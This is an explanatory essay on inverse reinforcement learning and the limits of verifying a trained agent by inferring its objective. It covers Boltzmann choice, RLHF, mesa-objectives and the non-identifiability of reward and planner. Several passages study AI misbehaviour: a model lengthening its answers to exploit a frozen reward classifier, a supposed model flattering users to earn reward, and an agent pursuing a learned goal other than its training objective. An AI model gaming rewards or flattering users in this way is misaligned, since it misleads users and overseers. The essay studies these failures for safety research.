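# Inferring an agent's objective in order to verify its behaviour, and the limits of doing so

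## Rewards, policies and inferring one from the other

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a driver, an animal, a robot or a computer program. IRL reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a stated objective and searches for behaviour that achieves it. Stuart Russell posed the problem in an extended abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998), and two years later Andrew Ng and Russell gave methods for solving it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Engineers have since used IRL to teach a helicopter advanced manoeuvres from recordings of an expert pilot and to predict the routes of taxis (Arora and Doshi, *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). IRL also underlies a proposal for making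 AI systems safer, which is to infer a trained agent's objective, check that objective, and conclude from it how the agent will behave in untested situations.

### States, actions and rewards

An agent moves between three rooms in a row, A, B and C, starting in A. At each step it can go forward, stay or go back, though going back in A leaves it where it is. Entering C earns a reward of 1 and ends the run. Every other step earns 0.

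This is a small Markov decision process (MDP), the usual formal setting for such problems. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the standard textbook, covers it in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. The *state* is the room the agent is in, and the *actions* are forward, stay and back. The *transition dynamics* give the probability of each next state for each state and action. In the three rooms these probabilities are all 0 or 1, but they would change if a slippery floor sometimes held the agent in place. "Markov" means that the state must include everything about the past that affects what happens next. If the door to C opened only for an agent carrying a key from A, the state would have to record whether the agent had the key as well as which room it was in.

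A *policy* is the rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. For example, "forward in A, forward in B" is a policy. This one fits in one line, but a modern system's policy is usually a large neural network.

The *reward function* scores each step. The *return* adds up the scores over a run, and a *discount* factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks the ones that come later:

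return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, the direct route from A to C earns 0 on the first step and 1 on the second, so its return is 0.9. Waiting one step in A first lowers the return to 0.81. Without discounting (γ = 1), every route that eventually reached C would return 1, so a faster route would be no better than a slower one. In an exercise by Sutton and Barto, a designer makes this mistake by giving a robot 1 for leaving a maze and applying no discount, and then sees no improvement.

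An *objective*, in the everyday sense, is whatever an agent is trying to bring about, and the reward function is its formal version. Treating the two as equivalent assumes what Sutton and Barto call the reward hypothesis, that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal.

### From reward to policy, and back

The forward problem is to find the policy with the highest expected return, given the reward function and the dynamics. The main tool for this is the *action value*, the expected return from taking a particular action now and acting as well as possible from then on. In room B, going forward has a value of 1. Staying wastes a step, so its value is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Going back puts the agent in A, where the best return is 0.9, so its value is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. An optimal policy always picks an action with the highest value. Anyone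 can find such a policy by hand for three rooms, but for large problems reinforcement learning finds an approximation by trial and error.

All of this assumes that someone can write down the reward function, which is often not the case. Sutton and Barto describe a chess program that is rewarded for capturing pieces and finds a way to capture them while losing the game. Arora and Doshi describe a car merging onto a motorway. A designer can easily reward the car for matching the traffic's speed, but a good merge also depends on the gaps in front and behind, and balancing these takes a lot of trial and error.

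The inverse problem is to find the reward function from the dynamics and the agent's behaviour. The behaviour is usually given as *demonstrations*, which are lists of the states an agent was in and the actions it took there. Someone who repeatedly watches an agent walk from A to B to C would naturally guess that it wants to be in C, though other reward functions fit the same walks.

### Optimal choice and Boltzmann choice

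Inferring a reward from behaviour requires a *behavioural model*, which is an assumption about how the agent's choices follow from its reward. The simplest one, which Ng and Russell used, is optimal choice, in which the agent always takes an action with the highest value. This model is brittle because a single mistake by the agent can rule out the correct reward. If the agent in room B steps back even once, that step has probability zero under the reward for entering C, so the observer has to reject that reward even though it is the correct one.

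Boltzmann choice allows for slips. The probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value multiplied by a constant β:

P(a | s) = exp(β·Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(s, a′))

Q(s, a) is the optimal value of action a in state s, and the denominator sums over all available actions so the probabilities add up to 1. Ramachandran and Amir brought this model into IRL in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In the three rooms, with β = 5, the model gives the following.

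| Room | Action | Value | Optimal choice | Boltzmann choice, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | forward | 0.90 | 1 | 0.44 |
| A | stay | 0.81 | 0 | 0.28 |
| A | back | 0.81 | 0 | 0.28 |
| B | forward | 1.00 | 1 | 0.50 |
| B | stay | 0.90 | 0 | 0.30 |
| B | back | 0.81 | 0 | 0.19 |

The constant β sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. At β = 0 all three moves are equally likely, and as β grows the choice approaches the optimal one. *Human irrationality* (Chan et al., 2021) describes this range. At β = 50 the agent in room B goes forward more than 99 per cent of the time. At β = 5 it often picks a worse move, and its expected return from A is about 0.68, compared with 0.9 for the best policy. The difference, 0.22, is its *regret*, the return it loses by not following the best policy.

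Given a behavioural model, an observer can use ordinary probability to infer the agent's reward. Suppose the observer considers two hypotheses, that the agent has the reward for entering C, or that it is indifferent and its reward is 0 everywhere. The observer sees one direct walk, forward in A and forward in B. With β = 5, the reward for C gives this walk a probability of 0.44 × 0.50 = 0.22, while indifference gives it 1/3 × 1/3 = 0.11. If the two hypotheses were equally likely at first, the reward for C is now twice as likely as indifference, and each further direct walk roughly doubles the odds again. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the agent's policy stays fixed while the observer watches, which Ramachandran and Amir state as a condition of their method. Their algorithm does the same calculation over a space of reward functions.

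Two papers give reasons for using the exponential rather than another curve that rises with value. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), Jeon and colleagues suppose an observer knows only that a person's choices fall short of the best reward by some fixed amount on average. The Boltzmann distribution is the one that satisfies this condition and assumes nothing else. In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026), Pitis derives the formula from a set of axioms. The central axiom is that the relative odds of two actions should not depend on what other actions are available. In room B, for instance, forward is about 1.65 times as likely as stay, whether or not the agent can also go back.

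Pitis meant the axioms for designing agents, not for describing people, and says that the central one fails when actions are near-duplicates. In the rooms example, if two identical doors lead from B to C and each counts as a separate action, the chance that the agent goes on to C rises from 0.50 to 0.67, although nothing it could care about has changed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes a more basic objection, that people fall short of their goals in more ways than noise around the best choice can describe. For example, someone who wants to save money but overspends every Friday is not making random errors.

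Even so, Boltzmann choice remains popular. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find that most current IRL algorithms assume optimal choice, Boltzmann choice or maximal causal entropy. Maximal causal entropy is a close relative of Boltzmann choice in which the agent maximises its return plus a bonus for keeping its actions unpredictable.

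### Imitation, and learning from preferences

A program can learn from demonstrations without inferring a reward. The simplest form of *imitation learning* fits a policy directly to recorded pairs of state and action, much as a program learns to label photographs. ALVINN, a self-driving system from the 1980s, learned to steer this way by copying human drivers. An imitator trained on the walks from A to C learns "forward in A, forward in B" but not the reason for going forward. If the corridor is rebuilt so that C lies behind A, the imitator still walks forward, away from C. A learner that had inferred a reward for entering C, and was given the new layout, would work out that it should turn round.

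An agent that imitates a demonstrator can fail even when its environment hasn't changed. A small mistake can take the agent into a state that the demonstrator never visited, where it has no example to copy and is more likely to make another mistake. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, identify these compounding errors as a central difficulty of learning from recorded data alone.

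Developers of language models commonly learn a reward from people's comparisons of answers, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They fit a reward model (a network that scores answers) to the comparisons, then train the language model to produce answers that score well (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). The fitting step usually assumes Boltzmann choice between two options, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2023).

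### Two uses of an inferred reward

Reward inference serves two purposes that are easy to confuse. One is to find out what people want, so that engineers can train an agent on the result. RLHF and the helicopter example both serve this purpose. The other is to find out what a trained agent is pursuing, and verifying an agent through its objective depends on this.

How accurately a reward must be inferred depends on what it will be used for. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that their learner would perform nearly as well as the expert it watched, as measured by the expert's unknown reward, even though it might never recover that reward. This guarantee is enough for an engineer who wants a helicopter to fly competently, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know the expert's objective. Skalse and Abate likewise say that a reward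 inferred for imitation need not match the demonstrator's real intentions, but one inferred to understand the demonstrator has to match them as closely as possible. A long record of success in training agents is therefore weak evidence that IRL can be used to identify an agent's objective.

The subject of the inference also differs. People are hard to model. Skalse and Abate cite a large body of behavioural research suggesting that people discount the future along a different curve from the one in the formula above, and that their attitude to risk affects their choices. A trained agent is easier to study in some respects, because an investigator can run it thousands of times, place it in purpose-built situations, and often read its action probabilities directly. But its choices may not be optimal or Boltzmann-rational for any simple reward.

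The mathematics is the same whatever kind of demonstrator is used, and Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on artificial agents. They generated random MDPs with between 10 and 1,000 states, gave each a known reward function, and recorded two kinds of agent acting in them. One had learned by reinforcement learning but stopped a little short of the optimum, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. Their method recovered the rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's did. They could measure this only because they had written the rewards themselves. When an agent's objective is in doubt, there are no known rewards to compare the inferred ones with.

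### Verification and distribution shift

*Verification* means establishing that an agent will behave acceptably over a stated range of situations, including untested ones. In the three-room example, the table is enough to verify a policy. If "acceptable" means never going back from B, the optimal policy passes and the Boltzmann policy with β = 5 fails, since it goes back about one time in five.

A policy quickly becomes too large to read in full. Sun and van der Schaar treat a language model as a policy whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible texts of ten tokens. Developers can test only a tiny sample of these, and the agent will later encounter others.

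*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations in the data and the ones that come later. The frequency of situations may change, as when an agent that always started in A now mostly starts in B. The dynamics may change, as with the slippery floor. There may also be new states, such as a fourth room. A test result holds for the conditions of the test, and Gleave and colleagues warn in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that a learned reward may encourage very different behaviour in an environment that differs even slightly from the one used for testing.

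## The argument for checking the objective instead of the behaviour

The proposal to check an agent's objective rather than its behaviour starts from the observation that a change in the environment can make a policy useless without changing the goal it served. This observation is as old as IRL. Arora and Doshi credit Russell's 1998 abstract with the point that a reward function transfers better than a policy. They explain that even a slight change, such as noisier transitions, probably makes a learned policy unusable because there is no straightforward way to revise it, while the reward function still applies and at most has to be extended to new states.

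Ng and Russell made the claim more strongly in 2000, calling the reward function, rather than the policy, "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Jordan Alexander quotes this phrase in *Learning from humans*, an introduction to IRL in The Gradient. McGill University's 2024 course slides still include the claim, labelled a "presupposition" and without the word "robust".

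In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell gave two uses for IRL: teaching a machine a skill, and finding the reward function that a natural system, such as a foraging bee, is optimising. The second use is closer to verifying a trained agent, but it assumes that the bee is optimising some reward. Verifying an agent therefore requires showing that a reward function describes the agent well, in addition to defining the task well.

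### Predicting behaviour from goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) supports that step with the example of a person trying to predict a chess computer's moves. The player could work from the laws of physics and the state of the circuits (the physical stance) or from the program (the design stance), but the best chess computers of the time were already too complex for either, even for their own designers. The player can still work out which move would be best, given the rules and the aim of winning, and expect the computer to make it. Dennett calls this the *intentional stance*, and it requires no knowledge of the mechanism. It also works on animals. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, anyone can predict which way it will go without having studied mice.

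Dennett treats the computer as if it had desires as a practical decision, without claiming that it really has them. This is useful when there is reason to think the system is well designed for some end and the other stances are unmanageable. Natural selection would be a reason to expect good design in creatures on an unknown planet. Training is a similar reason to expect it in a learned agent, since training favours policies that earn more reward, at least in situations like those in training.

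Dennett calls these predictions "very precarious". They depend on the system's information as well as its goals. Two chess computers with the same goal of winning may play differently if only one has the information that its opponent can't see four moves ahead. The observer must also be able to work out the best move. A weak player facing a strong program can't do this but can still predict losing, and predicting the outcome is often enough for a safety check.

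A more serious difficulty for verification is that the intentional stance assumes the system is well designed, while a verifier is looking for design flaws. Dennett recommends this stance to the computer's opponent, the design stance to whoever redesigns it and the physical stance to whoever repairs it, and holds that only the physical stance can predict a malfunction. He also observes that when a prediction about a person fails, we first revise our guess about what the person knew or wanted, and only later doubt that the person is rational. An observer who does the same with a trained agent can reconcile almost any attributed goal with the agent's behaviour, so the goal is hard to refute.

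### Succinct, robust and transferable

A small example shows what the three adjectives mean. An agent moves through a 10-by-10 grid one square at a time, either up, down, left or right. The goal can be on any square, and the run ends when the agent reaches the goal.

Written as a table, the policy needs an action for each combination of the agent's square and the goal's square. Each may be in any of 100 squares, so the table has 10,000 entries. The reward function is one line, "1 for entering the goal's square, 0 otherwise", so it is far more *succinct*.

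This comparison is slightly unfair, because a table is a long way to write a policy. In an empty grid, "go sideways to the goal's column, then go up or down" works just as well and is also one line. But if the grid has walls, an agent following this rule walks into the first one in its path, so the rule needs an exception for each wall, while the reward stays the same.

The reward is also *robust* to changes in the walls. Suppose a wall separates the top half of the grid from the bottom half, with one gap at the left-hand edge. When the goal is in the other half, the table sends the agent sideways to the gap's column and then through the gap. If someone closes this gap and opens another at the right-hand edge, an agent that follows the old table still goes to the left-hand edge, where it pushes against solid wall for ever and earns nothing. This happens for 5,000 of the 10,000 combinations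 of agent and goal position (2 × 50 × 50), so half the table needs reworking, while the line that defines the reward stays the same. Using the reward therefore saves writing and reading, but a planning program still has to compute the new routes from the reward and the new map.

A definition is *transferable* if it also works for a different agent. Suppose an engineer replaces the walker with a machine that steers like a car, whose actions are "drive", "turn left" and "turn right". A table entry of "up" is meaningless for this machine. The engineer can still train it on the old reward unchanged, because that reward scores only where the agent arrives. A reward that subtracted 0.01 for every step to the left would depend on the old set of actions, much as the table does.

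In all these comparisons, the reward defines what a designer wants. It describes what an agent does only if the agent, like the planning program, works out new routes when the map changes. A trained agent may be equivalent to the old table. If we assume that such an agent wants to reach the goal, we will predict its behaviour perfectly until the gap moves, but we will be wrong half the time afterwards.

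### Habits and tasks without a short reward

Some behaviour has no reward shorter than itself. Consider an agent that always goes right, wherever it is and whatever lies there. Its policy is one line. A reward that explains it is "1 for each move to the right, 0 for any other", which only repeats the policy in different words. The same trick works for any policy π that picks one action in each state:

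R(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise

An agent following π earns 1 at every step, the most this reward function allows, so π is optimal. An observer can therefore always find a reward function that makes a fixed policy optimal, but that function may be no easier to understand than the policy itself.

Very few habits can be produced by a reward function much shorter than the habit's own table. Suppose a habit assigns one of the four moves to each of the 100 squares. Each entry takes 2 bits, so the table takes 200 bits and there are 2²⁰⁰ possible habits. With a fixed map and a fixed planning program, each reward function produces only one habit. Fewer than 2¹⁰¹ reward functions fit into 100 bits or less, so fewer than one habit in 10²⁹ has a reward at most half as long as its table. Almost all of these habits have no pattern, and training tends to produce more orderly behaviour. But a short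 reward exists only when the behaviour has a pattern that planning can regenerate, and whether a given trained agent's behaviour has one is an empirical question.

Some tasks cannot be expressed by the usual kind of reward function, which depends only on the current state and action. Suppose a designer wants an agent to choose left or right and keep to it, and does not mind which. If "always left" and "always right" both earn the highest possible return from every square, then left and right are both best actions in every square. An agent that switches between them is then also optimal, which is what the designer wanted to exclude. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that such cases exist for each of three ways of defining a task. It also gives efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward for a given task and environment, or establish that there is none. Designers can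 sometimes fix the problem by adding information to the state, in this case the agent's previous direction, but an observer who infers a reward has to know that the state needs this addition.

### The argument in five premises

The case for verifying an agent through its objective has five premises.

1. The agent has an objective.
2. Its behaviour reveals that objective.
3. The objective is easier to check than the policy.
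4. The recovered version of the objective still holds in new situations.
5. Knowing the objective tells us what the agent will do.

The conclusion is that people can verify an agent in situations they have never tested, by inferring its objective and checking that.

In the grid, an observer might see the agent reach the goal in 20 of its 100 positions and infer the one-line reward. The observer finds nothing wrong with that line and concludes that the agent will also reach the goal in the other 80 positions and after the gap moves.

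Every premise can fail in this example. The agent may follow a table of habits and have no objective. It may be heading for a lamp that has always hung over the goal, and a reward for reaching either one would fit everything the observer saw. If the inferred reward is a large neural network instead of a line of text, understanding it may be as hard as understanding the policy. An inferred reward that worked for the old layout may mislead in the new one. Skalse and Abate prove that, for a wide class of behavioural models, a reward learned under one set of dynamics is not guaranteed to have the same optimal policies as the true reward under another. Even an agent whose objective is to reach the goal may plan too badly to find the new gap.

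The conclusion depends on all five premises, so moderate doubts about each add up. A verifier who is 90 per cent sure of each premise, given the ones before it, should be only 59 per cent sure that they all hold.

The most defensible version of the argument, however, requires the verifier only to rule out unacceptable steps, not to predict every step. The observer then doesn't have to find the single correct reward. If every reward that fits the record would lead to acceptable behaviour in the new layouts, the verifier can approve the agent without knowing which one it has. In the grid, the verifier could check both "reach the goal" and "reach the lamp", and approve the agent if following the lamp would do no harm. This works only if the correct reward is among the candidates and the verifier can examine them all.

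Training a new agent on an inferred reward requires much less than verifying a trained agent, which depends on all five premises. Abbeel and Ng treat the expert as maximising a weighted sum of known features, so they still assume an objective in some sense. But their guarantee concerns only performance, so the expert's behaviour can fit more than one objective, and nobody has to interpret the inferred reward. The engineers who taught a helicopter its manoeuvres inferred a pilot's preferences over 24 features, and they could judge the outcome by watching the helicopter fly. The premise about new situations matters here only if the machine will work in conditions that the expert's demonstrations did not cover.

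People also use IRL to predict other agents, which is closer to verification. Besides the taxi routes, Arora and Doshi cite work on slipping past a perimeter patrol by learning the patrollers' preferences and route. The intruder relies on every premise except the one about easy checking, because an intruder has to predict the patrol but doesn't have to approve of its goals. Success at this is evidence that inferred rewards can predict behaviour. But taxis and patrols repeat much the same journeys, so people soon notice a wrong prediction. A verifier has to predict behaviour in new situations, and may not get the chance to correct a mistake.

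### Testing and copying as alternatives

The obvious alternative is to test the agent's behaviour directly. This needs none of the five premises and can catch faults that checking the objective would miss. For example, a few dozen runs would almost certainly expose the Boltzmann agent's tendency to step back from room B, which its reward for entering room C does not reveal.

Testing can also put a limit on an agent's failure rate. If an agent passes 3,000 tests drawn at random from some range of situations, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that it fails in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 of those situations. This limit no longer holds under distribution shift, and a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too high if a single failure is a disaster. Testing every situation is impossible even in the grid, because a wall could stand in any of 180 places between neighbouring squares, which allows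 2¹⁸⁰ layouts, or about 10⁵⁴.

Another alternative is to copy an expert whose behaviour people already trust, hoping the copy deserves the same trust. Stanford University's *Imitation Learning* lecture notes describe a partial remedy for the imitator's compounding errors. The engineer runs the learned policy for a while, asks the expert what they would have done at each step, adds the answers to the training data and retrains. Repeating this brings the training data closer to the situations the policy actually encounters. However, the policy must be retrained every round, and the expert must remain available.

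Even then, copying works only in situations the engineer has consulted the expert about, or ones much like them, and it can't be used where there is no expert to copy. Alexander points out in The Gradient that people can easily tell whether a simulated figure is running properly, but could hardly specify the movements of all its joints. And an agent meant to outdo human experts cannot do so by copying them. An objective could still define good performance in these cases, so the argument remains attractive despite its five premises.

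### PARED, an explicit reward for a language model

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) argues for an explicit, inspectable reward. Developers usually train a language model on demonstrations by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches it to reproduce the expert's answers. Wiliński and colleagues object that this gives developers no objective they can inspect or reuse. Their method, PARED (Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations), is meant to supply one.

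They started from 4,000 demonstrations, which were answers that the model GPT-5.1 wrote for either adults or children. They also collected answers to the same prompts from the model they wanted to improve. They reduced each answer to eight numbers: a score for helpfulness, a score for harmlessness, the answer's length and five proportions describing its mix of topics. For each audience they then fitted a logistic classifier to tell the demonstrations from the model's own answers, using only these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products. This gives 44 coefficients that a person can read. The reward is

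r = log D(features of the answer)

where D is the classifier's probability that the answer is a demonstration. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to earn this reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. As the model changes, the researchers keep refitting the classifier to its latest answers.

The researchers tested PARED mainly on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model. Another language model compared the trained versions with the original on 400 new prompts per audience. Leaving out ties, the judge preferred the fine-tuned model to the original 79.0 per cent of the time. Adding PARED after fine-tuning raised this to 85.8 per cent. Rewarding the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores instead lowered it to 73.8 per cent, so the demonstrations evidently held information that those two scores alone did not.

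PARED did not always have the advantage. Without fine-tuning first, it reached only 72.1 per cent. On a second model, Gemma 3 4B, PARED after fine-tuning reached 61.8 per cent, while rewarding the two scores directly reached 75.9. The researchers also used a single judge, which they acknowledge may favour certain styles or lengths of answer.

One failure bears on whether a reward is easier to check than a policy. When the researchers fitted the classifier once and then froze it, the fine-tuned model's average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens. By the end, the classifier rated the model's answers above genuine demonstrations about 92 per cent of the time, but the judge preferred them to the original model's answers only 58.1 per cent of the time. The likely cause can be seen in the coefficients. Those on length were strongly positive for both audiences, so the model could raise its reward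 by writing more.

Refitting the classifier during training kept answers to about 648 tokens. Removing length from the eight features worked almost as well, giving 83.7 per cent even with a frozen classifier. Reading the coefficients before training and deleting that feature would have avoided most of the damage, whereas the fault would have been harder to find in the model's three billion weights.

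This is good evidence that people can check a reward built from a few named features. But the researchers trained the model on this reward and did not infer what the model pursued afterwards. Their choice of features also limits what the coefficients can reveal. If the model had learned to earn reward by flattering its users, and none of the eight numbers measured flattery, a reader of the coefficients would have seen nothing wrong.

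## Whether a learned agent has an objective to find

The first premise is that the agent has an objective. This is hard to test because people use "the agent's objective" to mean three different things: the reward its developers trained it on, a goal it represents internally and uses to choose its actions, and a goal its behaviour merely appears to serve.

### Trained-on, represented and as-if objectives

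*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which an agent's trained-on objective differs from its represented objective. Developers train an agent to find its way through mazes and reward it for reaching a door. Every door in the training mazes happens to be red. The reward for reaching doors is the trained-on objective, or "base objective". The agent may have learned to plan routes to red things, which would be its represented objective, or "mesa-objective". Nobody can tell which objective it has learned by watching it in the training mazes. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, an agent that had learned to seek red things would competently find its way to the red objects.

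The developers know the reward used in training because they wrote it, but checking that reward is not enough to verify the agent's behaviour. Once training ends, the agent computes its actions from what it has learned, without using the reward.

An agent represents an objective only if it has a particular kind of internal structure. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A network called TreeQN does this because its designers built in a search through possible future states. Other researchers have shown that networks can learn optimisation procedures in training. But many systems produce useful results without searching. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in the bottle because a person searched for a shape that would.

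Evolution is a looser comparison, which Hubinger and colleagues offer only as an analogy. It selects organisms for spreading their genes. Plants follow fixed rules of thumb, while people make plans, but often for other ends, and some decide not to have children.

The as-if objective, or "behavioural objective", is the one that perfect IRL would recover from the agent's behaviour. It is the most that IRL can provide, and how useful it is to a verifier depends on what produces the behaviour. If the agent plans towards an objective it represents internally, the as-if objective will probably resemble that objective and still describe the agent's behaviour when its surroundings change. If the agent acts from habit, the as-if objective only summarises what its habits have achieved so far.

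A trained network may also fall between these cases. It may have several rules of thumb that together push towards a goal in familiar situations but conflict in unfamiliar ones. Hubinger and colleagues assume that internal search is enough to produce coherent goals, but say it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient.

### Every policy is optimal for some reward

Finding a reward that fits an agent's behaviour does not show that the agent has an objective. A reward for exactly the observed actions fits any fixed policy, such as always going right. A reward of 0 everywhere also fits, since every policy then earns the same return. By this standard, even a brick has the objective of behaving like a brick. Hubinger and colleagues accept this and say that such an objective is neither interesting nor useful to know.

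A stricter test would require the agent's policy to be the only optimal one. This excludes the all-zero reward but still lets in far too much. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* that a policy is uniquely optimal for some combination of goal and environment exactly when it is deterministic, meaning it never chooses at random. A stone that always does nothing therefore passes. A policy that tosses a coin between left and right fails because its chance of success is the average of the chances for left and for right, so always going left or always going right must do at least as well, and the coin toss can't be the only optimal policy.

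The result changes if the agent has limited abilities. Consider a driver who wants the second of two identical exits and can't remember whether the first has gone by. A driver who always turns off takes the first exit, and one who never turns off misses both. Turning off with probability one half at each exit succeeds a quarter of the time, the best a driver without memory can do. A random policy can therefore be uniquely optimal among policies without memory. McGregor and colleagues analyse a version of this problem, and their results lead them to question whether behaviour can separate agents from non-agents even in principle.

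### Judging a goal by its predictions

The usual reply is that attributing a goal to an agent is justified only if the goal is shorter to describe than the behaviour it explains and also predicts further behaviour. A calculation shows how this test rules out the trivial rewards. Suppose an agent moves through a maze of 100 squares, and from each square exactly one of the four moves leads most quickly to any given target. An observer with no theory gives each move a probability of 1/4. Another observer, who supposes that the agent is heading for one particular square, gives the best move a probability of 0.85 and each of the others 0.05.

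The theory gains log₂(0.85/0.25) ≈ 1.8 bits over guessing each time the agent makes the best move, and loses about 2.3 bits each time it makes another move. Naming one target out of 100 squares takes log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 bits, which four best moves in a row are enough to offset.

A reward for exactly the observed actions never saves bits overall, because it saves 2 bits for each square the agent has visited but also takes 2 bits to write down the action for that square. It predicts nothing about squares the agent has not visited. The all-zero reward takes almost no bits to write down, but it predicts nothing about any square.

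MacDermott and colleagues propose a formal measure of goal-directedness, which Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) discuss in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. Under their definition, an agent is goal-directed towards an objective to the extent that assuming it optimises that objective predicts its choices well. A mouse that wanders at random through a maze scores lowest for the goal of reaching the cheese, and a mouse that always makes the single best move scores highest.

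The score depends on the layouts in which the observer collects the moves. In familiar layouts, an agent that follows the old table in the walled grid scores as well as one that plans. To tell habit from planning, the observer has to change the layout and check whether the prediction still holds.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no such measure can be objective. Some of their objections are technical. If the maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good and wandering looks the same as searching. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, every move is again optimal. They accept that researchers could probably handle these cases, for example by first estimating an agent's capabilities and then comparing its behaviour with the best it could do.

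Rajcic and Søgaard see a deeper problem in saying what the goal is. A mouse that goes after a piece of cheese may want that piece or any cheese, to eat now or to keep for later, and buffalo cheese may or may not count. It may even be looking for something yellow, without any notion of cheese. The goal is harder to identify when there are other agents. If two mice compete for the cheese and one walks away, the other has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the computation needed for such reasoning grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. They conclude that a score for goal-directedness describes how well a particular formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

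They argue that looking inside the system does not avoid the problem, because different systems can implement the same goal in different ways. To show this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks, and then trained another classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about goals, because the networks only sorted data points and did not act. The weights must also contain the information, since running a network on both tasks would reveal which one it had learned. The experiment shows only that the task is hard to identify from the raw weights.

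A verifier can accept much of the argument and still use goals. Whether or not "the mouse wants cheese" describes a real property of the mouse, an observer can use it to predict that the mouse will turn left, and then check. The vagueness of goals is a more serious problem. "Cheese" and "something yellow" lead to the same predictions in a maze where the cheese is the only yellow object, but to different ones in a grocery shop, so an observer who picks the wrong description will be wrong in the situations that verification is meant to cover.

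### Separating the goal from the planner

So far the observer has assumed that the agent pursues its goal fairly well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe an agent as a pair consisting of a reward R and a *planner* p, which is any rule that turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair fits the agent if applying p to R gives the policy the observer sees.

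Any reward R can belong to a fitting pair, because the observer can choose a planner that ignores R and always produces the observed policy. This pair is contrived, but some other fitting pairs are less so.

The agent that walks from room A through B to C may be maximising R, which gives a reward of 1 for entering C. It may instead be minimising −R, which gives a reward of −1 for entering C. Under −R, C is the worst place the agent could go, and it goes there because it always picks the worst available action. The table gives the action values in room B, again with a discount of 0.9.

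| Action in B | Value under R | Value under −R, if the agent keeps minimising |
|---|---|---|
| forward | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| stay | 0.90 | −0.90 |
| back | 0.81 | −0.81 |

The maximiser picks the highest number in the middle column and the minimiser picks the lowest in the right-hand column, so both go forward. They would also agree in any other building, because changing the sign of the reward and reversing the choice always cancel out. Watching the agent in more situations therefore cannot tell them apart, although an observer can reduce some other ambiguities in rewards by changing the environment.

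Armstrong and Mindermann add, using an earlier result, that a helper who knows the agent's policy but not its planner cannot act safely on the agent's behalf. Whatever the helper does, there is a reward function consistent with the policy for which the helper's regret is at least half the maximum possible.

The natural response is to prefer the simplest pair, much as the observer in the maze preferred a short theory. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Suppose that the shortest program for the policy is a million bits long. Any fitting pair yields the policy once a computer applies the planner to the reward, which takes only a short extra instruction. So no fitting pair can be much shorter than a million bits. But three useless pairs come very close to this minimum:

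- a planner that always produces the observed policy, with a reward of 0;
- a planner that takes whichever action pays most immediately, with a reward for exactly the observed actions;
- a planner that takes whichever action pays least immediately, with a penalty for exactly the observed actions.

Each of these pairs is only a few lines longer than the program for the policy, so a preference for simplicity cannot exclude them. It also cannot distinguish a sensible pair from its negative, which adds only two minus signs.

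Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible account of a person is probably longer than the useless ones, because it has to specify how far each decision falls short of what the person wants. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account has to get such details right, while the useless pairs contain almost no information about bias. People also disagree about what is rational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument. This part of the case is a conjecture with informal support.

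Critics of the conjecture point out that the sensible pair can be complicated without anything else being shorter. If a planner working on a reward produces the behaviour, that pair may be the shortest program for the policy. The useless pairs would then be slightly longer, because they are built from the policy. For example, a chess program's search procedure and its rule for scoring positions take up far less space than a list of its moves in every position.

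Critics also object that the same argument would show that simplicity is no guide in physics, a conclusion few people accept. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, and this too has useless versions, such as an empty starting state with a "law" that lists everything that will ever happen.

A defender can answer that physicists mainly need predictions. An agent's policy is enough to predict what it will do, but identifying its goal requires separating the goal from the planner. Excluding the three useless pairs by name helps little, because countless slight variations remain, and an observer who excluded them all would be supplying the answer rather than inferring it.

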